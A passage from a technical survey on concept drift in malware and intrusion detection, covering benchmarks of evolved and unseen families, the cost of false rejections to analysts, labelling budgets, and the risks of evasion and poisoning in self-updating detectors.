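*FARM* (2026) tests evolved and unseen malware families side by side, using BenchMFC, a dataset that separates Windows families into known, evolved and unseen groups. Each group has eight families with 500 samples per family. FARM uses an autoencoder to detect drift, then tries to learn both the evolved and the unseen families from a few labelled samples. Separating these two groups lets researchers check whether a method mistakes an evolved family for a new one, but the groups are equal in size, unlike those in a stream.

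How common new malware families are depends on whether one counts families or samples. *PhantomCall* (2026) compared malware from 2025 with a training set from 2024. Between 26% and 28% of the families in the 2025 test pools were absent from training, but they supplied only 3% to 5% of the labelled samples. Family labels were missing for 14% of samples, and very new families could be over-represented among these.

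*ACORN-IDS* (2026) addresses network traffic in which normal behaviour and attacks change at the same time. The system learns normal traffic patterns from confirmed normal data and adapts its features on an unlabelled stream. Across five datasets and two scenarios, its F1 was on average 62% higher than that of the best earlier unsupervised method, and its performance on unseen attack types was 58% higher. These are relative gains, so they don't show how many attacks the system still missed. The system separates normal traffic from attacks but doesn't identify known attack types.

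*IDSForge* (2026) follows the order of recording more closely. It uses CIC-IDS2017, a dataset of five days of network traffic, to learn rules for each server's benign traffic, and it classifies anything outside those rules as an attack. Monday contains no attacks, so every attack type is unknown after training on that day alone. Each later day adds confirmed benign traffic to IDSForge's training data, while two supervised detectors, TMG-GAN and ET-BERT, retrain on all labelled traffic so far, including attacks. The test set stays the same and contains attacks from the whole week.

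IDSForge had an F1 of 97.6% after Monday and 99.7% at the end of the week. After Tuesday, TMG-GAN reached only 78.6% and ET-BERT 63.3%, and they caught up only after the full week of data. Their scores after Tuesday are a clear example of supervised models failing on classes that nobody has labelled yet.

The test is much weaker evidence about drift. *IDSForge* assumes that benign traffic to a server is largely stable, and five days are too short to check this. The average volume that its rules covered grew from 0.12 to 0.68 on a normalised scale. An attack is more likely to look normal when the benign region is larger, although F1 didn't fall in this test.

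### What rejections cost analysts

The example detector from the discussion of scoring rejects 80% of unknown samples and 5% of known ones. Suppose a security company runs it on 100,000 samples a day, 1% of which belong to unknown families. Its analysts would get 800 true alerts and 4,950 false ones a day. The table shows how this changes with the false rejection rate.

| Known samples rejected | True alerts per day | False alerts per day | Alerts that are true |
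|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 800 | 99 | 89% |
| 1% | 800 | 990 | 45% |
| 5% | 800 | 4,950 | 14% |
| 26% | 800 | 25,740 | 3% |

The last row uses the rate from the earlier example in which the scores of known samples drifted by one standard deviation. If the company does nothing about such a drift, its analysts' queue more than quadruples even if no new families arrive.

Transcendent rejected about 19% of apps, an average of 26 a day from a dataset with about 142 apps per day. That is within the 80 samples a day that a team can label, according to an estimate quoted by Barbero and colleagues. At 100,000 samples a day, the same rate would produce some 19,000 rejections.

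CADE's precision would also fall if unknown samples made up a smaller share of the data. In the Drebin test where FakeDoc was the unknown family, with 132 samples, an 80:20 split of the other families would have left about 637 known samples in the test set. At its average precision and recall, CADE would have wrongly rejected about 0.8% of the known samples. With the same error rates but only 1% unknown samples, its precision would be 54% instead of 96%.

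A team that can label 80 samples a day cannot check all 800 true alerts, so it has to choose which to inspect. CADE puts the samples farthest from any known family first, but changed variants of old families could fill the top of the list. Yang, Guo and colleagues suggest grouping the rejections and inspecting a few from each group. The procedure in *An Adaptable Deep Learning-Based Intrusion Detection System to Zero-Day Attacks* (2021) clusters rejected traffic before experts label it and the model learns from it. If the 800 true alerts came from eight families in clean groups, a few dozen inspections could be enough.

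Many systems label a fixed number of samples each month. McFadden, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *DRMD*, describe current malware detection as a combination of a classifier, rejection and monthly labelling. They used reinforcement learning to train one model to both detect malware and decide when to ask for a label, and it had a higher AUT than standard classifiers.

A score that is good for rejecting samples is not always good for choosing which to label. *CITADEL* (2025) compared methods with a budget of 400 labels. In two comparisons, Transcendent did worse than an ordinary SVM that was given labels for the apps it classified with the least confidence. More labels may not be enough either. *McNdroid* (2026) found that a larger monthly budget improved some near-term results but did not fix the decline on apps from much later.

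### When the change is deliberate

Attackers can influence the stream because some of its samples come from them. They can alter a sample so that the detector accepts it (evasion) or try to influence what the model learns (poisoning). A fixed model is exposed to evasion, and a model that keeps learning is exposed to poisoning as well.

The risk is greatest if a model learns from its own decisions. sOSR, for example, updates its clusters with every sample it accepts, without anyone checking it first. Such a loop can fail even without an attacker. Barbero and colleagues found that DroidEvolver, an Android malware detector that updates itself with the labels it predicts, performed well for the first 20 months of a two-year test, then deteriorated as its wrong labels fed back into training. An attacker who controlled part of the stream might be able to steer a similar loop.

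Checking labels before each update breaks the loop, but at 80 labels a day, the model can learn only from a small part of the stream. Analysts also have to judge why a sample is unusual. *Backdoor Attacks During Retraining of Machine Learning Models* stresses that retraining should use samples that reflect genuine drift and discard those an attacker has planted. A rejection score alone doesn't distinguish them, since both can lie far from the old data.

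Another defence is to define "normal" only from verified data, as ACORN-IDS does. This protects the system only partly, because it still learns its features from the unlabelled stream. A frozen reference model would remove this weakness, but it would reject more and more legitimate samples as they drift.

There is little evidence on how well these defences withstand deliberate manipulation. Yang, Guo and colleagues assumed that CADE's training data contained no mislabelled or poisoned samples, and left attacks on CADE to future work. Barbero and colleagues mention two methods that reject manipulated inputs by inspecting a neural network's internal layers, but both apply only to deep learning for images. *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* (2026) has since begun to test CADE and Transcendent against such manipulation.
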